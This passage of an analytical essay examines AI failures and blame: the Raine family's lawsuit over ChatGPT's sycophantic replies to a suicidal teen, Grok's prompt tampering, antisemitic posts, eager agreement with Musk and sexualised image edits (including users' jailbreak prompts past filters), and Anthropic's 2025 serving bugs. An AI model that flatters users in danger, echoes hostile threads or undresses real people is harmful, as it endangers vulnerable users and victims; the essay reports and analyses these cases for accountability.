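These are a plaintiff's allegations, and some are stronger than others. Availability at all hours is hardly a fault by itself. The phrase "exactly as designed" also fits badly with the complaint's claim that OpenAI's Model Spec was meant to prevent the harm that killed Adam, since behaviour that broke the specification would not be exactly as designed. The family could make a more careful claim that OpenAI, in trying to build a warm and engaging chatbot, accepted too great a risk that it would agree with people in danger.

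In its court response of 25 November 2025, OpenAI attributed the harm, to the extent that it had any "cause", to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to a news report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. OpenAI pointed out that its terms of use prohibited asking for advice about self-harm. It also cited a clause limiting its liability, under which users were not to rely on ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth.

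The company also argued that its safeguards had worked. Its answer to the complaint says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also accused him of disguising his intentions to get past the safety filters, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint had quoted selectively from the chats. It submitted the full transcripts to the court under seal, though the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

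More than 100 referrals are evidence that some safeguards operated. But the plaintiffs describe thousands of chats in their complaint, and acknowledge that ChatGPT sometimes gave crisis resources before continuing with the same subject. So both sides could be describing the same record accurately. A jury would need to know what ChatGPT wrote after each referral and how its answers changed over the months.

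### Design defect and failure to warn

The Raines allege defective design and failure to warn, but not the third kind of product defect, a manufacturing defect. They bring each claim in both strict liability, which does not require proof that OpenAI was careless, and negligence, which does. The suit also includes an unfair-competition claim, a wrongful-death claim for the parents' own loss, and a survival action, which lets them pursue the claims Adam would have had if he had lived.

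California allows plaintiffs to prove a design defect in two ways, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* in 1978. One is to show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The Raines use this argument, according to a Minnesota law journal's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But consumers may not yet have settled expectations about how a chatbot should respond to someone in despair.

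The other way is to weigh the design's risks against its benefits. Once the plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the benefits were greater. Plaintiffs have to prove less under this test than under the *Restatement*'s test of a reasonable alternative design.

The Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology that blocked users from obtaining copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If so, a similar block on those conversations was clearly feasible. But a hard block could cut off a person in distress from a conversation that was helping, and it would also stop some novelists, students and worried relatives. A chatbot that refused to discuss methods of self-harm but continued to offer support and referrals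 would avoid some of these problems.

The failure-to-warn claim is narrower. A general notice that ChatGPT can be wrong does not warn parents that a teenager may become emotionally dependent on it. But the family would also have to persuade a jury that a better warning would have changed what they or Adam did.

### The limits of a misuse defence

"Unforeseeable" is the most important word in OpenAI's list, because under California's standard jury instructions misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Such misuse counts as the sole cause of the harm. Foreseeable but careless use can still reduce the damages, much as the Miami jury divided fault between Tesla and the driver.

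Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of use. The company banned requests for advice about self-harm, which shows that it expected some people to make them. Its May 2025 postmortem also described testing models' answers about suicide before release. Nor is it extraordinary for a teenager to get around a filter, although a company can do less to protect users who hide what they want than those who ask openly.

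OpenAI could more convincingly argue that it foresaw dangerous questions but not months of emotional dependence. In the same postmortem, it wrote that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it had not seen as much even a year before. Its research on emotional reliance may weaken this argument, depending on when that research began.

The terms of use probably protect OpenAI less than they appear to. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to let manufacturers define the scope of their own responsibility for defective products. California also generally lets minors cancel their contracts.

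OpenAI's better defence may be to dispute that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. The company says its response to the lawsuit includes difficult facts about his mental health and circumstances. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for another's suicide. A jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT's design was a substantial cause of his death, which is harder to prove than that the chatbot gave bad answers.

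OpenAI could also dispute whether a chatbot's words are a product. In an early ruling on related points in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most claims proceed in a lawsuit against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, over a teenager's death. The judge also rejected the company's free-speech argument, though only at a preliminary stage, as Bloomberg Government noted.

### Later suits and rulings

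Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on 6 November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). One suit concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose parents blame the switch to GPT-4o for his mental illness and death, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

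Some of these suits go beyond product liability. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), four of them allege a breach of California's law against deliberately encouraging or aiding suicide, and treat that breach as negligence. Deliberate encouragement would be hard to prove because the company's own specification discouraged the behaviour.

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) brought 12 cases together, including the Raines'. OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge could take over, and did not address whether ChatGPT was defective. Later that month, in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked the public to "reserve judgment", saying that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is a fair point, but it also applies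 to OpenAI's own filings.

A federal ruling in April 2026 was also procedural. The judge refused to pause a suit over a murder-suicide while a similar state case continued, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) also lists five new private suits that week. The states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged. But their main charge is that OpenAI falsely claimed its products were safe. This may be easier to prove than a design defect, since a state can often show that a company misled consumers without proving that the product caused a particular death.

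Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also made this kind of argument in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman, a ChatGPT user, was planning and had no duty to warn anyone. If the gunman never told ChatGPT his plan, this argument is stronger than it was in the Raine case, because Adam had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts.

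On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. No reported ruling had decided whether GPT-4o was defective, and no trial date for the Raines had been publicly reported.

### What OpenAI chose and what it changed

In the April update, ChatGPT learned to earn the rewards that OpenAI had set, but the resulting flattery violated the company's Model Spec. The flattery was therefore a defect that OpenAI's design choices produced. The Raine case is less clear because the full chats and OpenAI's internal documents have not been tested at trial.

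OpenAI accepted some risk when it launched the April 2025 update, because it knew about sycophancy, had no release test for it and went ahead despite its testers' doubts. If the *Times* is right that the testers identified sycophancy as the problem, the case against OpenAI is much stronger. Comparable evidence about Adam's death would be warnings from before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 or from the months he used it. The families allege that such warnings existed, but OpenAI's admissions about April 2025 do not prove that they did.

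In April, OpenAI could have taken the safer option of keeping the existing version while it investigated. That would have delayed the update's other improvements and meant overruling users who seemed to like the new version. In the Raine case, OpenAI could have set firmer limits on conversations about self-harm and protected minors better, though this might have shut out some people who wanted help.

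The fixes in April addressed OpenAI's decisions as well as the model. OpenAI restored the old version, but it also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. These promises make sense only if the launch process was part of the cause.

After the Raines sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and by February 2026 it was developing tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Courts usually don't accept later repairs as proof of a defect, but the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not cover strict liability. The Raines may therefore be able to present the parental controls to a jury.

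## Three explanations for Grok's failures

OpenAI explained ChatGPT's flattery in two posts under its own name. The explanations for the failures of Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, are harder to attribute. In May 2025 xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for replies about South Africa that nobody had asked for, and in July it blamed a faulty update for antisemitic posts. When people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children around New Year 2026, many news outlets gave the cause as "lapses in safeguards", an explanation that Grok itself had generated in reply to a user.

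Grok's failures are public because people on X, the social network Musk also owns, tag Grok's account in a post and the answer appears underneath for anyone to read.

### The modified prompt of May 2025

In May 2025 Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball, animals and taxes. Czopek (2025) points out in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that there is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers, but Musk and President Donald Trump were promoting the claim at about the same time.

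On 15 May xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to stop employees from changing them without review.

By this account the software worked, because Grok followed an instruction, though poorly. One reply called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts had described it as imagined. The word "unauthorized" attributes the failure to one person's conduct, much as "user error" did at Amazon. But xAI's promise also implies that an employee got a political instruction past checks that were the company's responsibility.

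xAI had already had a warning. In February 2025 users found that Grok's instructions told it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, wrote that an employee had "pushed the change because they thought it would help". He blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and said Musk had not been involved. xAI reversed the change, but three months later somebody could still alter the prompt without approval.

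### Old instructions and a new aim in July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok generated antisemitic replies, praise for Hitler and posts that referred to Grok as "MechaHitler". In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025), sixteen members of Congress from both parties wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. xAI stopped the replies that evening and apologised later in the week.

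Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's technical account. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated an "upstream code path", which is software that helps prepare the language model's input before the model runs. The company described this code as independent of the model itself. The update unexpectedly brought back instructions that xAI had stopped using, and it was live for 16 hours.

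To find the cause, xAI's staff ran ablations, experiments in which they removed parts of the instructions to see whether the behaviour changed. They identified three lines as the cause. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

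These lines could plausibly have produced hate speech. If a user tags Grok under a thread full of abuse, the model receives the thread and an instruction to match the thread's tone. xAI concluded that the lines had led Grok to put engaging replies ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce any leanings already in the thread.

However, xAI had also been trying to make Grok less "politically correct". Musk announced on 4 July that the company had improved Grok "significantly". Over the same weekend xAI changed the published prompt, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". In June Musk had asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", which he planned to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is harmless and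 that Michelle Obama is a man.

The technical account and the political one are mostly compatible. Old instructions can return by accident, but someone at xAI wrote them deliberately, and the line about offending people closely resembles the one the company had just published. The accident explains why Grok received those particular words on 7 July, but not why xAI wanted a chatbot with that attitude.

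The accounts conflict over which instruction caused the posts. The timing supports xAI's account, because the published line was already in place before the code update and the worst posts came within hours of the update. But the published line and the old lines may have worked together, as OpenAI thinks several individually harmless changes did in ChatGPT. xAI could settle this by running Grok on the same threads with the old lines, the published line, both, and neither. It named the instructions it held responsible but did not publish its test results.

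The claim that the cause was independent of the language model is true only in the sense that xAI had not changed the model. What a model writes when told to match a hostile thread still depends on its training. Another model with the same three lines in its instructions might have produced rude jokes instead of praise for Hitler. Alex Mahadevan, an AI expert at the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from X posts, which can be full of conspiracy theories. He also said a single sentence in the instructions can fundamentally change a chatbot's responses.

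Musk's own explanations varied. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to be manipulated. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, he later blamed "a system prompt regression" that had allowed people to manipulate it. A regression is a fault that an update introduces or brings back, which matches xAI's account of the returning instructions. Musk also shifted some of the blame to users, but Engadget reports that no one had asked for some of the Nazi references.

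Musk had blamed the models a few weeks earlier. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) quotes his complaint of "far too much garbage in any foundation model trained on uncorrected data". A foundation model is the large general-purpose model on which a chatbot runs. If bad training data contributed to the July posts, the model was part of the cause, and xAI's word "independent" was misleading. But Musk's remark is weak evidence about the cause of the antisemitism, because he made it before the incident, was talking about every company's models, and was mainly annoyed that Grok repeated what he called legacy media.

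Grok 4, which replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, provides better evidence that the trouble went beyond three old lines, because two of its failures involved no forgotten instruction. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that when users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. xAI said the model had inferred that it should agree with its maker, and changed the system prompt again.

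The members of Congress asked Musk what had happened to the review he had promised in May, and whether xAI planned versions of Grok in which antisemitic comments would count as "a feature rather than a bug". The question about the review was more useful, because xAI's apology did not make clear whether the July update bypassed the new checks or the reviewers let it through. OpenAI's postmortem, by contrast, had described how the company approved its update despite testers' doubts.

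### An admission written by the chatbot

In December 2025, Musk's companies made Grok's image generation and editing features available to all users, according to Virginia's lawsuit. A stranger could then reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and the edited picture would appear under her post. Some of the edited pictures were of children.

In early January, CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* reported that Grok had "acknowledged" lapses in safeguards, and called this an admission. The chatbot's posts also described the pictures of minors as "isolated cases" and said it was "urgently fixing" the problem. When CBS asked xAI for comment, the company replied, "Legacy Media Lies". Reuters put "Grok says" in its headline, and Newsweek wrote that Grok "Apologizes".

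In *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, published in The Present Age, Parker Molloy objects that the chatbot had only produced text that looked like an apology after users prompted it to write about the incident. Molloy argues that the headlines would lead readers to think someone at xAI had found the fault and was fixing it, when the company had only sent reporters an automatic insult. The people who built Grok and set its limits could then avoid questions.

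*Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (Lorenz, 2026) gives the best evidence for this argument. Some of Grok's replies to users were remorseful, but many others defended what it had done. A company that had investigated the failure would not hold both positions at once. Lorenz compares quoting Grok's replies as the company's response to quoting headlines from Google's search results as Google's official response to a scandal.

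People commenting on the story also mistook the chatbot's words for the company's. CBS quoted Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence, who criticised "xAI" for calling the cases isolated, a word that came from the chatbot. Even Molloy, later in the same essay, lists "lapses in safeguards" among the excuses that xAI gives after every scandal.

The technology journalist Casey Newton, though, told Lorenz that he had some sympathy for reporters who had asked the company for a comment, received only abuse and had nothing else to quote. xAI had also blurred the distinction between its own statements and Grok's by posting its July apology on Grok's account, where the automatic replies appear. In the same week, that account generated replies calling MechaHitler a "bug-induced nightmare". In May 2025, newspapers had reported that Grok blamed a "programming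 error" for a reply casting doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.

A reporter can deal with this by describing the text as the chatbot's output and leading with the company's refusal to answer. Molloy suggests the headline "xAI Responds to CSAM Reports With 'Legacy Media Lies'" (CSAM is child sexual abuse material). The chatbot's explanation might have been correct, but it wasn't evidence of what had gone wrong inside xAI.

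Grok appeared to take the blame for the people who ran it, which is closer to Nissenbaum's account of the computer as a scapegoat than to Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a machine.

### Spicy Mode and the missing risk assessment

A lapse is a temporary failure of something that normally works, but much of the evidence from before January suggests that xAI had chosen loose limits.

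xAI marketed Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy questions" which other systems reject. In 2025 it introduced Spicy Mode in its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, and promoted it as a way to tell "edgier" stories. When a reporter for The Verge tried the mode that August, it made topless videos of Taylor Swift, although she had not asked for nudity. Gizmodo's reporters found that it made sexual deepfakes of famous women but only took the shirts off men.

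The Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) says that the federation and its allies, fifteen groups in all, asked authorities on 15 August 2025 to investigate Grok Imagine. At the time, the feature was part of a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use real photos. The complaint came more than four months before the scandal, and the companies later made image editing easier to access.

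There is also evidence that few people worked on safety. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Vergnolle compares this with an outside estimate of 83.5 million monthly users. The comparison is rough, since much safety work is automated and other staff may have shared it, but three people could hardly have tested a public image editor thoroughly.

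Vergnolle also examined the risk reports that X has to produce under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the dangers of their services. X had published three annual reports, and none assessed Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, and that X should have covered it. It is up to the European Commission to decide whether the law required this. Someone at xAI may still have considered the danger without X reporting it.

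None of this shows that xAI wanted pictures of abused children, which its terms prohibited. On 14 January Musk wrote that, with adult content enabled, Grok was supposed to allow upper-body nudity of "imaginary adult humans (not real ones)". Under that rule, an image that undressed a real woman was a defect.

However, the rule was hard to enforce, because the software has to judge from a picture and a short request whether a person is real and whether she is an adult. Virginia alleges that the published instructions made this harder, because they told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that "teenage" and "girl" do not necessarily mean someone is underage. Both words can describe adults, but in a tool that makes sexual images, a wrong guess can produce a sexual image of a child.

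Errors also add up at this scale. A filter that stopped 99 per cent of prohibited requests would still let through 10,000 images in a million attempts. Copyleaks, a company that sells tools for detecting AI content, told CBS News that it had found thousands of sexually explicit Grok images in a single week. Vergnolle reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but her source, a campaign group called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimated the number of sexualised images of children, which is a broader category. Even if the true number were much lower, the cases would be too numerous to call "isolated".

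xAI could have used a simpler rule and refused to undress anyone in an uploaded photo. Grok would then not have had to guess the person's age or whether she had consented. The rule would have blocked some harmless requests, such as a swimwear designer's edit of her own model's picture.

### What X blames on users, and what it restricted

X holds that people who prompt Grok for illegal content are responsible for it. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a November 2026 statement in which X's safety team said that neither X nor Grok allows sexual material showing minors or explicit pictures of real people without their consent. The team said that users had deliberately bypassed the safeguards, and that the company had since tightened its protections and was working with law enforcement.

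xAI has taken this argument to court. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that other people were suing xAI on the opposite theory at the time. A month later it sued an Arkansas photographer accused of making explicit images of minors from his clients' pictures. According to gen-ai.news' *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok* (2026), the company argues that he bears full legal responsibility.

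If the accusations are true, such users are far more to blame than a Tesla driver who bends down for a phone, because they intended the harm, but their guilt does not clear the company. The claim that users got round the safeguards is a fair description of those who traded "jailbreak" prompts, worded to defeat a filter, but it doesn't describe the early requests well, because many people simply asked Grok, publicly and in plain words, to remove a woman's clothes.

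In January, X stopped non-paying users from generating or editing images. Virginia's lawyers wrote that this "simply made that generation profitable". The criticism is a little unfair, since paying users are easier to identify and fewer people can make requests. But a paywall doesn't separate lawful edits from unlawful ones. X then announced limits on editing images to show real people in revealing clothes.

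A group of state attorneys general acknowledged that xAI's changes appeared to have reduced the volume of such images, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. However, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before suing.

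### Regulators and courts in late 2026

Neither the British regulator Ofcom nor the European Commission had reached a finding on the images by early December 2026. Ofcom opened its case in January under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), Ofcom determined in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so its case concerns only X. That leaves out Grok's separate app and website, where Virginia alleges people could still make the images.

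On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that it had found that unverified accounts could reach age-restricted pornography in certain circumstances, and that X had fixed this. The problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe X failed in the duties still under investigation, it must issue a provisional notice and let the company respond before it decides. It can then fine X up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

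The European Commission was still investigating X under the Digital Services Act on 3 December, when Vergnolle called the case a test of whether the law can be enforced. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if regulators don't use the ones they have. She also reports that the US administration is pressing regulators to scale back enforcement.

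In the United States, the claims are still allegations. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports on a class action, filed on 23 January 2026, that describes women and girls as the victims. The plaintiffs say that xAI knew the danger and chose to profit from it. StateScoop reported that Baltimore was the first American city to sue X. In a later proposed class action, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI recycled abusive outputs to train Grok (Law360, *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*).

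Virginia and Oregon sued companies including X and SpaceX on 23 November 2026. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns xAI and has renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. Both states say the companies misled consumers about their safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, which is closer to a claim of bad design. Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, while Oregon's law allows up to $25,000.

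OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) notes that both complaints draw heavily on investigative journalism. The complaints therefore add less independent evidence than a reader might expect from their length, although the states may obtain internal documents as the cases proceed.

The officials' wording has also become firmer. In their earlier letter to xAI, the attorneys general wrote that the ability to make these images "appears to be a feature, not a bug". Virginia, in its complaint, called weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". The permissive marketing supports that description of the safeguards, but it doesn't prove that the companies intended every image the safeguards failed to stop.

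### Defects and decisions in the three episodes

| Question | South Africa replies, May 2025 | Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Sexualised images, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Grok do what xAI had specified? | It followed an instruction that, by xAI's account, nobody had approved | No, but the returning instructions resembled ones xAI had just published | Partly: xAI allowed sexual images of imaginary adults, but prohibited those of children |
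| Had someone accepted the risk? | xAI knew from February that an employee could push through such a change | xAI wanted a less "politically correct" chatbot, but no public evidence shows that anyone expected praise for Hitler | Yes, on strong evidence: the companies widened access after public warnings about deepfakes |
| Was a safer design available? | A review that one employee could not bypass, at the price of slower changes | Tests on hostile threads before the update, which would have delayed it | A refusal to undress anyone in an uploaded photo, which would have blocked some harmless edits |
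| What did the fix change? | xAI published its prompts and promised stricter review | xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the system around it | X limited editing to paying users, then restricted edits of real people |

"Bug" reasonably describes how the old instructions returned in July. xAI's explanation would have been better if it had also said why the review failed to catch them.

The January restrictions are more revealing, because X could have imposed them before it opened the editor to everyone. xAI also kept Spicy Mode. When SpaceX filed to go public in 2026, it warned investors that the mode could expose the company to regulatory and reputational risks, according to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*. The filing shows that the company kept offering the feature after acknowledging those risks in writing, though companies list almost every conceivable risk in such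 filings, and this warning came too late to show what xAI knew in December.

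## When "bug" was the right word: Claude's degraded answers in 2025

Critics had good reason to suspect that decisions lay behind Grok's failures, but such suspicions can be wrong. In August and September 2025, many users of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, believed the company had deliberately weakened it to save money. Anthropic blamed three bugs in the systems that run the models, and most of the evidence supports this.

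Most of the complaints were about programming. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints about declining Claude code quality* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who found Claude "significantly dumber". Some people suspected throttling, or a switch to a quantised model, which stores its numbers less precisely and costs less to run. Others blamed the users, saying their conversations had grown too long or their code too complicated.

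Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, noted that complaints about models getting worse often prove unfounded, but that this time a botched upgrade had made two models worse, one of them for 56.5 hours. There had been some reason to doubt the complaints. Willison (2024) had quoted an Anthropic employee, Jason Clinton, who responded to similar complaints about an earlier Claude by explaining that the model was a fixed file running on identical servers, and that he saw nowhere "drift could happen". But a model's answers also depend on the software that runs the file, and the 2025 faults were in that software.

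### Three faults in running the models

Anthropic published *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) on 17 September. It explains that the company runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and intends users to get the same quality from all of them.

| Fault | When it began | What it affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August | Routing corrected on 4 September, everywhere by 18 September |
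| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some requests to Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, and to Sonnet 4 until 2 September | Configuration reversed |
| Likeliest next word dropped | 25 or 26 August | Some requests to Haiku 3.5, probably also to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Code reversed for Haiku on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September |

The routing fault sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version of Sonnet 4, which could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common. The routing was also "sticky", so if a user's request went to the wrong server, their follow-up messages probably would too.

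About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, which can happen even when only a small share of traffic is affected. If 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted independently, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30 per cent chance (1 − 0.992^45) of having at least one misrouted. In practice, sticky routing concentrated the bad answers, so some people had whole sessions spoiled and others noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud were mostly unaffected. The misrouted share peaked at 0.18 per cent on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's.

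The corrupted output came from a misconfiguration of the servers that use Google's TPU chips. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then picks a token based on those probabilities. The misconfigured servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and some code contained syntax errors.

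The remaining fault was hidden in the compiler for Google's chips, the program that translates code into instructions for them. When Claude writes, the software considers only the most likely tokens, taking enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 99 per cent. Finding these tokens exactly means sorting a list spread across tens of chips, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely tokens. The compiler fault sometimes made this method drop the most likely token instead.

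Suppose that after "The capital of France is", the model gives "Paris" a probability of 90 per cent, "a" 6 per cent and "the" 4 per cent. If the software that picks the next word mistakenly drops "Paris", only the other two words remain, and the chance of "a" rises from 6 to 60 per cent. The software can then no longer pick the right answer, even though the model calculated it.

Anthropic's engineers had found a related problem in December 2024. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could rank different tokens first, and the most likely token occasionally disappeared. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. The workaround had also been hiding the fault in the approximate method. That fault was hard to catch because it appeared or disappeared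 depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running.

### The evidence for an accident

Anthropic denied ever reducing quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". A company accused of this would probably deny it whether or not it was true, so the technical details matter more than the denial.

The symptoms are hard to explain as a way of saving money. A cheaper model might write worse code, but putting Thai characters into an English answer saves nothing, and sending ordinary requests to servers built for very long ones has no obvious savings either. Each fault also had a definite start, and Anthropic removed it by undoing or correcting a particular change, without altering what it wanted Claude to do. The company replaced the approximate method with an exact one and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

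Efforts to improve efficiency still contributed to the problems. The approximate method was a shortcut to save time, and the corrupted output came from an error in a performance optimisation. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces a notice of 29 August in which Anthropic wrote that it often made changes to improve "efficiency and throughput" while intending to keep the same quality. Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, also acknowledged capacity problems in July and August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Users who suspected cost-cutting were probably wrong about Anthropic's intentions, but it was reasonable to think that computing power was short.

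Outsiders could check little of this, because the dates, the traffic shares and the list of faults all come from Anthropic. A user who ran the same test questions every day could have shown that the answers were getting worse, but not whether the cause was a bug or a cheaper model. The compiler fault is a partial exception, because Anthropic published code that engineers with access to Google's chips could run to reproduce it.

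Anthropic also claimed too much when it attributed the reported problems to "infrastructure bugs alone". Its engineers reversed the compiler-related change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they had not reproduced the fault in that model. Some of the thousands of complaints must have come from hard tasks or bad luck, as the sceptics had suggested.

### What Anthropic had chosen to monitor

The routing fault lasted a month before Anthropic corrected it, and the company relied heavily on its users to find the problem. It thanked them in its official incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that had helped isolate the bugs.

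Anthropic's own tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the final result can still look fine. It also did not run its quality tests continuously on the servers customers were using, where the misrouting happened. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the change that made the misrouting worse, but staff did not immediately connect the two. The company had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes in its systems.

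A more defensible obstacle was Anthropic's privacy rules, which restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The rules protected users but also kept engineers from seeing the failures they needed to reproduce. Lifting the restriction would have let engineers find the bugs sooner, but at a considerable loss of privacy, whereas better tests on live servers would mostly have required money and staff time.

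InfoQ quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent absence of unit tests, which automatically check one small piece of code. He complained that Anthropic's code for the compiler fault only printed results, and that the company planned to rely even more on broad evaluations. A unit test could have checked that the most likely token always remained among the candidates. But the fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so even that test might have missed it.

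These choices explain why the bugs lasted so long, but the bugs themselves were not design choices, because nobody at Anthropic had decided that Claude should lose its most likely word. Uber, by contrast, had decided that its car should wait a second before braking.

### The Claude Code changes of 2026

Anthropic's next major postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), attributed weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) called them "product changes", which is accurate because only one involved a bug.

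On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, a setting for how long the model reasons, from high to medium. High effort sometimes took so long that the program seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent answers but was much faster on most tasks. After users objected, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff".

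Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote as bcherny on the forum Hacker News that a dialog had told users about this change and let them opt out. Most people kept the new default, so the company's choice of default still mattered.

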